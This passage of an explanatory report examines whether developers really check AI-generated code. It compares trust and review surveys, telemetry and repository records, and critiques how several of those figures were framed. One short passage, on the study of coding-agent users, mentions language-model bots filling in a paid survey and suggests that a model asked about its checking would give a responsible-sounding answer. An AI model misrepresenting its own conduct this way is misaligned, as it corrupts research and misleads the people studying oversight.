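# What developers say about checking AI-generated code, and what they do

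## What checking AI-generated code involves, and what would count as a gap

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes in response to a person's request. Developers get it from coding assistants and coding agents. A coding assistant suggests code while a person types or answers questions in a chat window. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps, editing a project's files and running commands. Checking is anything a person does to find out whether the code is right, from a quick look to hours of testing.

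In several surveys since 2023, most developers said they distrust AI-generated code, and many said they check it. Other researchers have recorded developers at work, collected logs from their tools, or counted reviews in code repositories, and they often find lighter checking than the survey answers suggest. This difference matters for any claim that humans oversee AI-written software. Its size depends on what counts as checking and on which checks leave evidence.

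### One change, from prompt to merge

For example, a developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to make the checkout page reject expired discount codes. The agent finds the function that applies discounts, then asks for permission to run a command. The developer's answer is an action approval. It concerns what the agent does on the machine, which may not show up in the code. A command can delete data and still leave the finished code looking fine. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of those careful reviewers also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

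The agent then edits the function and presents a diff, a display of the lines the change adds, removes or alters. The developer can read it, scroll past it or simply accept it. Many tools collect telemetry, meaning automatic records of user actions, which can show which suggestions a person accepted, rejected or edited afterwards, and when they accepted them. It is much harder to find out whether anybody read the lines first, and doing so usually takes a screen recording or an eye tracker. The developer might also open the shop on her own computer and type in an expired code. That is probably the most useful check for this particular change, but the project's history won't record it.

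The next step is the commit, which saves the change in the project's history with a name, a time and a short message. Some projects require a promise at this step. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy, for example, allows only a human to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution's legal origin, and makes that human responsible for "reviewing all AI-generated code". The line is good evidence that a person accepted responsibility, but weak evidence of what they did, because the policy doesn't define reviewing.

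In many teams the commit then goes into a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, describes the steps in *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*. A reviewer opens the diff, comments on individual lines, ticks each finished file as "Viewed" and then chooses "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines "Approve" as a signal that the changes are ready to merge, but doesn't specify how the reviewer reached that view. Google's book on software engineering defines its equivalent, "looks good to me", more specifically, as meaning that another engineer finds the code understandable and agrees that it does what its author claims. In both cases the record consists of a name, a time and a verdict, plus any comments.

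Review records also do not always show whether a person checked the code. Authors on GitHub cannot approve their own pull requests. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who receives finished work from Copilot, the company's AI tool, cannot supply a required approval for it either, so somebody else must review it. A developer who runs an agent on her own computer and submits the result under her own name counts as its author, and her reading of the agent's code leaves no review record. A pull request that nobody else reviewed may therefore contain code that its submitter tested for an hour. An approval, meanwhile, no longer has to come from a person. Since September 2026 administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number, though the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve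 pull requests* (2026).

Automated tests usually run at about this point. These small programs feed prepared inputs to the code and compare the results with expected ones. They leave the clearest record of any step, a dated pass or fail, but it records a machine's check. A person's part is to have written the tests, or at least read them. GitHub holds back automated runs on its agent's pull requests until a person clicks a button, because the runs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Clicking the button is not a judgment of the code, and administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026 (GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

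The last step is the merge, which makes the pull request part of the shared code. A merge alone is poor evidence that the code was checked. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists required reviews and required tests as options that each project may turn on, and administrators can bypass them by default. A required test also counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped". Projects can set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets whatever requirements exist.

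Most traces of checking therefore come from the later stages, where other people and machines check the code. The developer who asked for the code does most of her checking early, and hardly any of it is recorded in the repository.

### What "I reviewed it" can mean

A developer who says they reviewed the discount change could have done any of several things, listed here roughly from least to most effort.

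- **Glancing at the diff.** This is enough to notice that the agent changed forty files when two would do.
- **Reading every line.** A reader at this level can catch a reversed comparison or a leftover debugging statement.
- **Understanding the change.** The developer can explain why these lines produce the wanted behaviour in this program. That takes in code outside the diff, such as a second function that applies discounts to gift cards and that the agent left alone.
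- **Running it.** She types in an expired code and the page rejects it.
- **Writing tests.** She turns such trials into permanent ones and adds awkward cases, for instance a code that expires today for a customer in another time zone.
- **Having a colleague review it.** A second person comes without the first one's assumptions, and may in turn do anything from a glance to a full set of tests.

The order is only approximate, and a higher level need not include the lower ones. For example, people run code without reading it and approve code without running it. Professional guidance does set a standard. Under Google's public guide, reviewers should look at every line in the general case and be sure they understand what all the code is doing, but they may scan some material, including "generated code". Programmers have long used that phrase for files that a tool produces mechanically from a specification.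 Applying it to a language model's output would be a stretch, though a busy reviewer might do so.

When researchers ask people to describe their checks, the answers cover most of these levels. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 written accounts from scientists who program, each about one real task, and could classify 506 of them. Running the code came up in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5%, reading it in 19.4%, using a test suite in 2.8% and review by a colleague in 2.0%. The figure for test suites may be a little low, because the researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent mentioned something like unit tests. Nearly all the respondents were at American universities, and professional developers have different habits. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was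 not reliably related to the checks they reported.

Of the coding-agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Only 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer. More than two in five did not select inspecting diffs, which is what many outsiders would take "code review" to mean.

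Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have verified a pull request well enough to approve it. For pull requests written by people, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written ones, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own ability to reason through all the critical cases. Such reasoning is hard to measure from repository records, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or skipped it.

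The reviewers have decent grounds for being wary of tests. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share the same errors. In the shop example, the agent might treat a code marked "31 December" as expired from the start of that day, while the marketing department meant it to work until the end of it. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably use the same interpretation and pass.

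How carefully developers check AI code also depends on the stakes. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer described reading through AI code before running it, another called testing "the main thing", and several admitted being more lenient with internal or experimental work than with code meant for real users. A developer who makes this distinction can truthfully answer "yes, I review it" while thinking of production code.

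### Attitude, stated practice and behaviour

Discussions of this subject often confuse three things: an attitude ("I don't trust AI code"), a stated practice ("I always check it") and observed behaviour, which is what a recording, a tool log or a repository shows the person doing. In a critical review of the research, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that philosophers and psychologists treat trust as an attitude, whereas some software researchers have measured it by how often developers accept suggestions. Acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and what happens if the code is wrong, so it is an unreliable measure of developers' attitudes.

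So a developer can distrust AI code and not check it without contradicting herself, though this may be unwise. She may skip the diff because the script is for one afternoon's use, or because she expects the team's tests and reviewers to catch mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call a version of this "trust laundering", in which weak trust in the AI's output is replaced by stronger trust in the processes around it.

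If nine in ten respondents to a survey distrust AI code and only half say they always check it, the gap is between two survey answers, and every respondent may have told the truth. The finding suggests that many people act less cautiously than their distrust would warrant, but it includes no observations of what they do. To show that self-reports are wrong, researchers have to compare what people say they do with what they actually do and find that the two disagree.

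A fair comparison between what developers say and what they do needs the same people, or at least similar people, and a record that can show whether they made the check they claim. For example, if a developer says she reads every diff before committing, a screen recording of her committing changes without opening their diffs would show that her statement is false. A pull request without a colleague's review would not, because she never claimed that a colleague would look.

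### Counting developers and counting changes

Developers can also seem dishonest because surveys count developers, while repositories and tool logs mostly count changes. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, 48% of developers said they always check AI code before committing it. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers who match that figure, the 48 are telling the truth and make 10 changes each. All the numbers in this example except the 48% are invented.

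| | The other 52 make 10 changes each and check 70% | The other 52 make 30 changes each and check 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by the 48 who always check | 480, all checked | 480, all checked |
| Changes by the other 52 | 520, of which 364 checked | 1,560, of which 468 checked |
| All changes | 1,000, of which 844 checked | 2,040, of which 948 checked |
| Share of changes checked | about 84% | about 46% |

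In both columns, 48% of developers say they always check AI-written code. On the left-hand team, only 16% of AI-written changes go in unchecked, far fewer than the half that the survey answer might suggest. On the right-hand team, people checked only 46% of changes, which might lead an analyst to conclude that some of the 48 had exaggerated, though all of them answered truthfully. The share can fall below 48% only because the people who check less also make more changes. If everyone made the same number, truthful answers would guarantee that at least 48% of changes were checked.

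The survey percentage cannot show whether they do. Checking can also be measured by lines instead of changes. If the 52 skip mainly one-line fixes and read the large rewrites, the checked share of lines will be well above the checked share of changes. If they approve the large rewrites without reading them because nobody has the patience, it will be well below.

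## Surveys of trust: Stack Overflow from 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for programmers, and journalists and executives often quote its annual Developer Survey on whether developers trust AI. The company began asking about AI tools in 2023, when 44% of respondents used them. That share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Reported trust fell between 2024 and 2025 and then, by the company's account, nearly tripled in 2026. Stack Overflow asked much the same question about trust in 2024 and 2025, but it introduced new answer options in 2026, which account for most of the reported rise.

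### The five-point scale, 2023 to 2025

Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" as part of their development workflow. Of the 37,302 people who answered, 43% trusted it (2.7% highly and 40.3% somewhat), about 30% distrusted it (22.5% somewhat and 7.9% highly), and 26.6% neither trusted nor distrusted it. The company's text gives 31% for distrust, perhaps from adding rounded numbers, and describes the split as similar to the one in 2023.

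These figures probably describe people who already used AI. About 37,600 respondents said they currently used AI tools, and nearly the same number answered the trust question. If so, the 30% excludes developers who avoided AI because they distrusted it.

The same survey produced a much higher figure when it asked what challenges a respondent's company or team faced in using AI tools: 66.2% ticked lack of trust in the output. Respondents could tick several challenges, and could tick this one because a colleague was sceptical, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds personally distrusted AI. The difference shows how much a trust figure can depend on the wording of the question, even within one survey and one month.

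More than 49,000 people took part in the 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that distrust had risen from 31% to 46%. The results page, as quoted in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), gave the same 46% and reported that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools, including 3% who highly trusted it. But Stack Overflow's own summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reported that trust had fallen from 40% to 29%.

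The two trust figures probably differ because the summary excludes people who highly trust AI. Its starting point of 40% matches the 40.3% who "somewhat" trusted AI in 2024, without the 2.7% who highly trusted it. Subtracting the 3% who highly trusted AI in 2025 from 33% leaves about 30%, and rounding could explain the remaining point. Trust fell from 43% to 33% if both groups are counted, or from 40% to 29% if only those who somewhat trust AI are counted, and either comparison is fair. Comparing 43% in 2024 with 29% in 2025 mixes the two measures and overstates the fall. Stack Overflow's chief executive repeated the lower pair of figures, in rounded form, in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*.

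The 2025 survey also asked why developers would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks in the future, and 75.3% chose not trusting the AI's answer as a reason. The press release said that 75.3% of users "don't trust AI answers". This figure is easier to misuse than the other two from 2025, because a developer who trusts AI most of the time could still have chosen that reason.

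Distrust was the most common view on the direct question in 2025, but fewer than half of respondents expressed it. The decline in trust between 2024 and 2025 looks real, at least among respondents. Trust among people learning to code also fell, from 49.1% to 37.4%. Stack Overflow later suggested that a neutral option introduced in 2025 had shifted some learners' answers, but the 2024 scale already had a neutral option, which 23.4% of learners chose.

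### New answers in 2026

Stack Overflow ran the 2026 survey from 23 June to 5 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a Russian news report whose title means roughly "Programmers are hooked on AI but still afraid to trust it". It received 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered the trust question. That question now concerned "the output from AI tools or AI agents", with no mention of accuracy. The answers had changed far more. In place of a scale from high trust to high distrust, Stack Overflow (2026) offered six statements, five of which began with "I trust it" or "I do not trust it". In shortened form they were:

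| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | 6,872 |
| Trust for many tasks, though not for important decisions | 16.3% | 2,329 |
| Trust only where the risk is low | 16.3% | 2,326 |
| No trust for most tasks | 12.3% | 1,754 |
| Trust for many tasks, important decisions among them | 6.6% | 949 |
| Unsure, or doesn't use AI | 0.5% | 74 |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

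The 31% differs from both trust figures that the company had published for 2025, 33% and 29%. It matches the share that the company reported as *distrusting* AI in 2024, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

Even with the starting point corrected to 33%, the comparison would be unsound because the answer choices changed. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, uses it for small scripts and looks over the result might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, with the same opinion, she could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", or the answer about low-risk tasks, and Stack Overflow would count her among the 87%. The old scale also had a neutral midpoint, and people who had chosen it now had to pick from statements that mostly began with "I trust it" or "I do not trust it".

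The size of the change, and even its direction, depends on which of the new answers an analyst treats as equivalent to the old "trust":

| Answers counted as trust in 2026 | Share | Apparent change from 33% in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% | down 26 points |
| Also many tasks, but not important decisions | 22.9% | down 10 points |
| Also low-risk tasks only | 39.2% | up 6 points |
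| Also when the output is easy to verify | 87.2% | up 54 points |

No row is the right one, because nobody answered both versions of the question. Stack Overflow could have measured the change by putting the old question to half the respondents and the new one to the other half. Under its own rules for the questionnaire, a substantially different question should get a new identifier so that older answers remain interpretable.

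The survey's question about how favourably developers view AI tools offers a rough check on the apparent rise in trust, because its answers still ranged from very favourable to very unfavourable. The share with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, as trust also fell, and then rose only to 62% in 2026. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 20.4% to 21.5% between 2025 and 2026. A developer can like a tool without trusting it, but if trust had really risen from a third of developers to almost nine in ten, their general opinion of the tools would probably have moved by more than two points.

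The tools developers used also changed. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% of respondents used AI agents, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. So even if the question had stayed the same, many respondents would have had something different in mind, such as a finished change across several files rather than a suggested line.

### Being able to verify is not verifying

The most popular answer in 2026, trusting AI output "when I can easily verify it", doesn't show whether developers actually verify it. A developer who chose it may mean that she checks the output before trusting it, or that she gives AI only work where a mistake would be obvious. She may also find it reassuring that she could check, and so not bother. In the online shop from the earlier example, typing an expired discount code into the checkout page takes a minute. A developer could choose this answer because that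 check is so easy, and still merge the change without doing it.

The answer also doesn't cover code that is hard to verify. Some of the 48% presumably refuse to use AI for such code, while others use it and worry. The question was about output in general, which for many developers includes explanations and search results as well as code.

Stack Overflow's summary narrowed the wording further, saying that 48% trust AI "only when it comes to low risk, easily verifiable tasks". The answer those people chose doesn't include the word "only" or mention risk. Another 16.3% picked a separate option for low-risk work. Antipov went beyond that, concluding that developers leave the final check to a person wherever a mistake could affect the product, its security or a team's decision. The trust question didn't cover who makes the final check, though the conclusion may be true of many teams.

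The 48.0% is also easy to confuse with Sonar's 48%, which is an unrelated figure about how many developers say they always check.

No edition of the Stack Overflow survey appears to have asked how often developers check AI-written code. The AI section of the 2024 results covers use, favourability, expected benefits, trust, complex tasks, job threats, ethics and challenges at work. It reports that 13.2% of AI users used the tools for "committing and reviewing code", but this refers to AI helping with review rather than people checking AI-written code. Stack Overflow added 15 AI questions in 2025, on topics such as agents, effects on work and "vibe coding" (generating software from prompts).

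The 2026 results page has a heading about how AI users verify AI-generated answers, but the result under it is an opinion about a feature: 93% consider it at least somewhat important for an AI tool to cite its sources. A link to a source may help a developer confirm a fact about a programming language, but she can't use it to check whether the shop's discount function handles time zones correctly.

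In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% said they were visiting the site more often to check the source of information in AI answers. This is the closest the surveys come to measuring a checking habit, but it covers only one kind of check on one website. The most common complaint in 2025, which 66% of respondents selected, was of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Developers must have caught some errors to complain of this, so many of them were looking at the output or running it at least some of the time. The survey result doesn't show how often they did so or how many errors they missed. These surveys therefore don't establish whether developers always check AI code or rarely do.

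### Google's DORA survey

DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and deliver software, also asks about trust in a survey. For its 2025 report on AI-assisted development, it asked respondents how much they had trusted "the quality of AI-generated output at work" over the last three months. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists the possible answers as "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal".

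DORA's scale measures how much developers trust AI, with no option for active distrust. A developer who "somewhat distrusts" AI on Stack Overflow's older scale might choose "a little" on this one. An analyst who counts every answer above "not at all" as trust would then include that developer, much as Stack Overflow's 87% would. The DORA question also covers a limited period and asks about quality, which is broader than accuracy, since accurate code can still be slow or hard to maintain. Percentages from the two surveys shouldn't be plotted as a single line on a chart.

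In its research on what helps organisations benefit from AI, DORA measured adoption by combining how much people trust AI, how much they rely on it and how often they turn to it when they meet a problem. It combined the three because they are "highly interrelated", so people who trust AI more tend to use it more. The heavy users and the heavy distrusters are therefore to some extent different people, which helps correct the picture of a profession that uses AI constantly while distrusting it.

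DORA came closer than Stack Overflow to asking about checking. One of its items is about the effort people put into "critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy". This doesn't measure how often they check. A developer who spends an afternoon studying one alarming change and accepts the next thirty unread could honestly report a lot of effort.

### Who answers

Stack Overflow finds its respondents mainly through its own channels. In 2024 it used messages on the site, blog posts, emails, banner advertisements and social media. It acknowledged that its most engaged users were more likely to notice them. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) also asked people to share the survey as widely as they could. The survey software blocked access from several places, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and the company warned of possible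 problems in China.

A large number of answers doesn't correct this. If the 14,304 people who answered the trust question in 2026 were a random sample of developers, the 48.0% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. But they are volunteers, and that margin covers only chance variation in sampling, not the difference between people who take a long Stack Overflow survey and people who don't. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question.

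Changes in who responds can also look like changes of opinion. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, against 22% in Germany. If a tenth of the whole sample had been Indian developers instead of German ones, overall trust would have been 3.4 points higher. A swap like this could explain a movement of two or three points, but the ten-point fall from 2024 to 2025 is too big for that explanation alone, as it would take a swap of almost 30% of the sample.

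The number of usable responses also fell, from 65,437 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026. Over the last year, the share of respondents who work alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping more developers work alone, which is plausible, but a change in who volunteered for the survey could also explain the rise. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 question about AI use refers to a person's "role at work", where earlier editions asked about the development process. In addition, 64% of respondents say they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions now that they have AI. The developers who rely on AI most may have stopped visiting and so never seen the invitation. If so, the survey understates trust, though nobody has measured by how much.

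## Surveys that ask developers how they check

Stack Overflow's surveys don't cover how often developers check AI-written code, but several companies and research groups have asked. In the Sonar survey mentioned earlier, 48% of developers said they always check it. In another survey, 82% of respondents said developers review most or all of it by hand. Both figures can be accurate because the two questions were very different.

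### Sonar's 96% and 48%

The lower figure comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar surveyed 1,149 people online in October 2025. All of them wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work within the past year. Just over half lived in North America. The report's last chapter recommends SonarQube, the company's own code-analysis tool.

Sonar gave respondents a list of statements and asked how far they agreed with each. Only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", and the other 96% became the developers who "don't fully trust" it. Another statement was "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it":

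| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

The 27% who somewhat agreed that they *always* check gave an ambiguous answer, but most of them probably meant that they usually check.

Sonar counts only "completely agree" as a yes in both of its headline figures. This groups developers who have mild reservations about AI code with those who think it is mostly wrong, and developers who skip checking the odd one-line fix with those who never check. Either cutoff is defensible on its own, but together they make the gap between distrust and checking look about as wide as the answers allow. At least 17% of respondents somewhat agreed that AI code is correct. If "somewhat agree" counted as a yes on both statements, at most 79% would lack trust in AI code and 75% would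 say they always check it, leaving hardly any gap.

Sonar still has a point. Even if everyone who fully trusts AI code was among the 52% who didn't completely agree that they always check it, that leaves 48% of the sample (coincidentally the same share as those who completely agreed) who had some doubt about AI code and didn't say they always check it. Roughly half of respondents therefore seem to have admitted to incomplete checking, though they could easily have claimed otherwise. Surveys about good habits often suffer from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It may have inflated the share who said they always check, but it clearly didn't sway everyone.

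Sonar's statement also misses checks made after a commit, because it specifies "before committing." The developer at the online shop might let her agent commit its work in small steps, then read every line of the diff before opening a pull request. She would still have to disagree with the statement. Sonar didn't define "check" either, so a glance and a morning of testing both count.

### How "not always" became "don't"

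The word "always" began to disappear in Sonar's own press release, which kept it in the text but dropped it from the headline, "96% Don't Fully Trust Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It" (Sonar, 2026).

ITPro went further in the headline of *So much for 'trust but verify'*, reporting that "nearly half" of developers "don't check AI-generated code". In Sonar's survey, 48% said they always check, so even counting everyone else as not checking gives 52%, which is more than half. Somebody may have mistaken the share who always check for the share who don't.

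Sonar asked whether reviewing AI-generated code takes more or less effort than reviewing code written by developers, and 38% said more while 27% said less. The same headline also misreported this result as 38% skipping the check because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. Some of the 38% may well check everything.

TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* correctly reported in its summary that 52% "don't always check for errors", but its headline referred to developers who "don't check it anyways".

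Sonar's other results rule out the stronger claim. In the same survey, 95% of developers said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Only 14% disagreed with the statement about always checking, and even a developer who checks nine changes out of ten could reasonably disagree with it. An accurate headline would have been that about half of developers don't claim to check every time.

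### Other company surveys, and what the sponsors sell

Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and controlling the software packages that companies build with, surveyed developers in 2025. ITPro reported that 42% said their codebases were now largely AI-generated, and "only 67%" said they actively review code before deployment, the point at which software goes into use. This figure may be higher than Sonar's 48% partly because deployment comes later than a commit, which gives developers more chances to check, and partly because the reported wording doesn't include "always".

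The 82% comes from a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …*, reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part, and 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

In that survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, but only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. These answers are compatible if much manual review means reading a diff without being able to explain all of it.

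Like Sonar's figures, the 26% includes only people who chose the strongest answer, so it leaves out anyone who was fairly confident. It also has no baseline for human-written code, which reviewers don't always fully understand either.

The 82% figure is partly second-hand, because respondents were describing what developers do, and an engineering leader may know a team's rules better than its habits. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, so "manually review" could mean something different in each team. Another finding is that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Given the 82%, many of these organisations presumably have a person review the code as well, but the survey doesn't show how much that person adds.

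Two companies that sell software-testing tools have also published surveys. One of them, Sauce Labs, questioned 400 American executives and engineering leaders for *The enterprise AI code verification crisis* (2026) and concluded that verification had fallen behind the volume of AI-generated code. Executives can report on budgets and failures, but few will know whether anybody read a particular diff.

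Tricentis found that 60% of organisations had shipped untested code and that 32% had done so knowingly, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code*. An organisation counts towards the 60% even if it released only one small untested change, so the figure is a poor guide to how much code goes untested. ITPro attributed the result to the growing use of AI, but Tricentis had found a slightly higher share, 63%, a year earlier. If AI were the main cause, the share should have risen. AI may still have changed why organisations ship untested code, since three in ten blamed the volume of AI-generated code.

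Headlines can also make ordinary use of AI-generated code sound like a failure to check it. Cawley (2026) covered a November study for TechRadar under the headline *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. The word "admit" makes shipping such code sound like wrongdoing, though a team can check all of it first.

Every sponsor of these surveys sells something that a worried reader might buy. Sellers of checking tools may want to find that developers check too little, and much of the material fits that suspicion. In *The AI trust gap*, a post on Sonar's website, Okuneva suggests that teams in a rush "may be letting their guard down" and points to SonarQube as a remedy. The report has no figures on why developers skip checks, so rushing is a sensible guess at the reason.

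But these companies can also profit when developers check diligently. A tool can do the checks that developers skip or save time for those who check everything. Sonar emphasized the effort that reviewing takes, and 45% of LeadDev's respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A finding that developers check enough without much trouble would be awkward for a seller, and none of these companies reports one.

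CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company sells automated review, so it benefits if customers come to see that as normal.

Sponsorship doesn't make the percentages wrong. Its influence is easier to see in which questions a company asks, where it sets the cutoff on a scale and which figures it describes with "only". For example, in the chapter on its own product, Sonar writes that developers who don't use SonarQube were "80% more likely" to report that AI had led to more outages and incidents. The shares were 7% of non-users and 4% of users, a difference of three percentage points. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the size of their employers.

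### Careful with code, quicker with approvals

University researchers have less commercial interest in the results, though they also benefit from reporting a striking contrast. In the survey mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues asked coding-agent users about the past month, collecting answers in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and offered $6 for a valid response.

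The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions, 251, came from respondents who finished suspiciously fast. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and one answer began "A strong survey response would be:". Other online surveys on this subject could attract similar answers, and a language model asked whether it checks its code would probably give a responsible-sounding reply.

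In this sample, 61% of the careful code reviewers (64 of 105) often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that careful code review doesn't necessarily carry over to approvals. The data support that conclusion but don't show that careful reviewers are unusually lax about approvals.

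The figure is also higher because it includes anyone who often waved through "at least one type" of action, out of the seven the researchers asked about. For individual types, the share of the whole sample ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. The researchers point out that quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable. They didn't ask about lists of pre-approved actions, which many agents allow and which reduce the number of requests a developer sees.

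Developers who said they inspect diffs were less likely to approve actions without a close look for four of the seven kinds of action, including commands that can destroy data. But 70% of respondents who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users hear more such stories and face more requests.

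In the same sample, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Since 52% also said they carefully review most or all of it, at least a fifth of respondents must have said both. These respondents probably think careful review doesn't require reading every line. Half the sample also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

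### Stricter standards for AI pull requests

Wu and colleagues mostly asked developers about checking their own agents' work. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners about reviewing other people's pull requests. Each respondent answered the same questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes written mainly by AI.

The researchers gathered 3,873 email addresses from public code repositories and also advertised on LinkedIn. They received 261 responses, which is fewer than 7% of the addresses even if nobody came through LinkedIn. People who answer a long questionnaire about reviewing AI code probably care about the subject more than most developers do.

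In this group, 61.1% said they need more evidence before approving an AI pull request than a human one, 27.6% said they need about the same, and 11.3% said they need less. Rahman and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available. For a human-written change, 19.4% would block approval until they had settled the doubt, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt was 19.8% for human-written changes and 5.5% for AI-written ones.

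Asked how they verify complicated logic, respondents picked about as many methods for AI-written changes (2.90 on average) as for human-written ones (3.03), but the mix was different. For AI-written changes, more respondents run or inspect tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written changes) and more rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, compared with 11.1%). Fewer ask for clarification (50.0%, compared with 70.9%), presumably because the person who prompted an AI may not be able to explain its code.

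Fewer also said they step through AI-written code in their heads, 46.2% compared with 56.4%. This is a little odd because more of them named their own reasoning as what finally convinces them to approve AI changes. They may have taken "reasoning through critical cases" to mean something broader than tracing the code, or the answers may be imprecise.

The paired design compares each person with themselves, which removes differences between strict and lenient reviewers. It also makes the purpose of the survey easy to guess. Respondents who have just described how they treat human-written changes may feel that their answers to the same question about AI ought to differ. But the researchers offered ways to report no difference, and plenty of respondents used them, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. However, it is easy to say you would block a merge in a questionnaire, where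 no colleague is waiting for the change. Merge records can help test how strict reviewers are in practice.

### One task, in the respondent's own words

In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues instead asked scientists who program to think of one real task for which they had used AI and write down how they "determined" that the output was acceptable. Respondents had no list of good practices to tick. As reported earlier, 52.8% of the usable accounts mentioned running the code, 2.8% mentioned a test suite and 2.0% mentioned a colleague.

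Written answers show differences that a tick-box question would miss. One scientist built two small data files with known answers and ran the AI's code on them. Others ran the code once to see whether an error message had gone away. O'Brien and colleagues classified all of these checks as running the code. In 31 of the 88 accounts about fixing errors, running the code was the only check mentioned. For charts, just over half of respondents looked at the picture, and one wrote "I probably accept it immediately". Another admitted to reading less of the code as the work became longer and more complicated.

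These accounts probably leave out some checks. The researchers counted only what respondents explicitly wrote, so a scientist who described studying a finished chart wasn't counted as having run the code that drew it. People also omit steps that seem too obvious to mention. They are less likely to omit colleague review, since people tend to remember asking a professor to look over a script.

The same respondents also answered closed questions about how they program in general. In those answers, 28.7% reported regularly using unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual pieces of code, and 33.6% reported regular code review. Each figure is at least ten times the share who brought up that check when describing a particular task with AI.

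The two figures can differ without anyone lying. A scientist might test the software her laboratory shares but not a script that recolours a bar chart. She might also have tested the AI's code and not thought to write it down. The true rate of testing for these tasks is therefore probably above 2.8%, and could be well below 28.7%.

### What different questions bring out

The results look less contradictory with the questions beside them.

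| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 1,149 developers and managers | Always checking AI code before committing | 48% completely agree, 27% somewhat agree |
| Cloudsmith, reported by ITPro | Developers | Actively reviewing code before deployment | 67% |
| LeadDev, reported by Kerner | 377 engineers and leaders | Manual review by developers before merging | 82% say most or all AI code |
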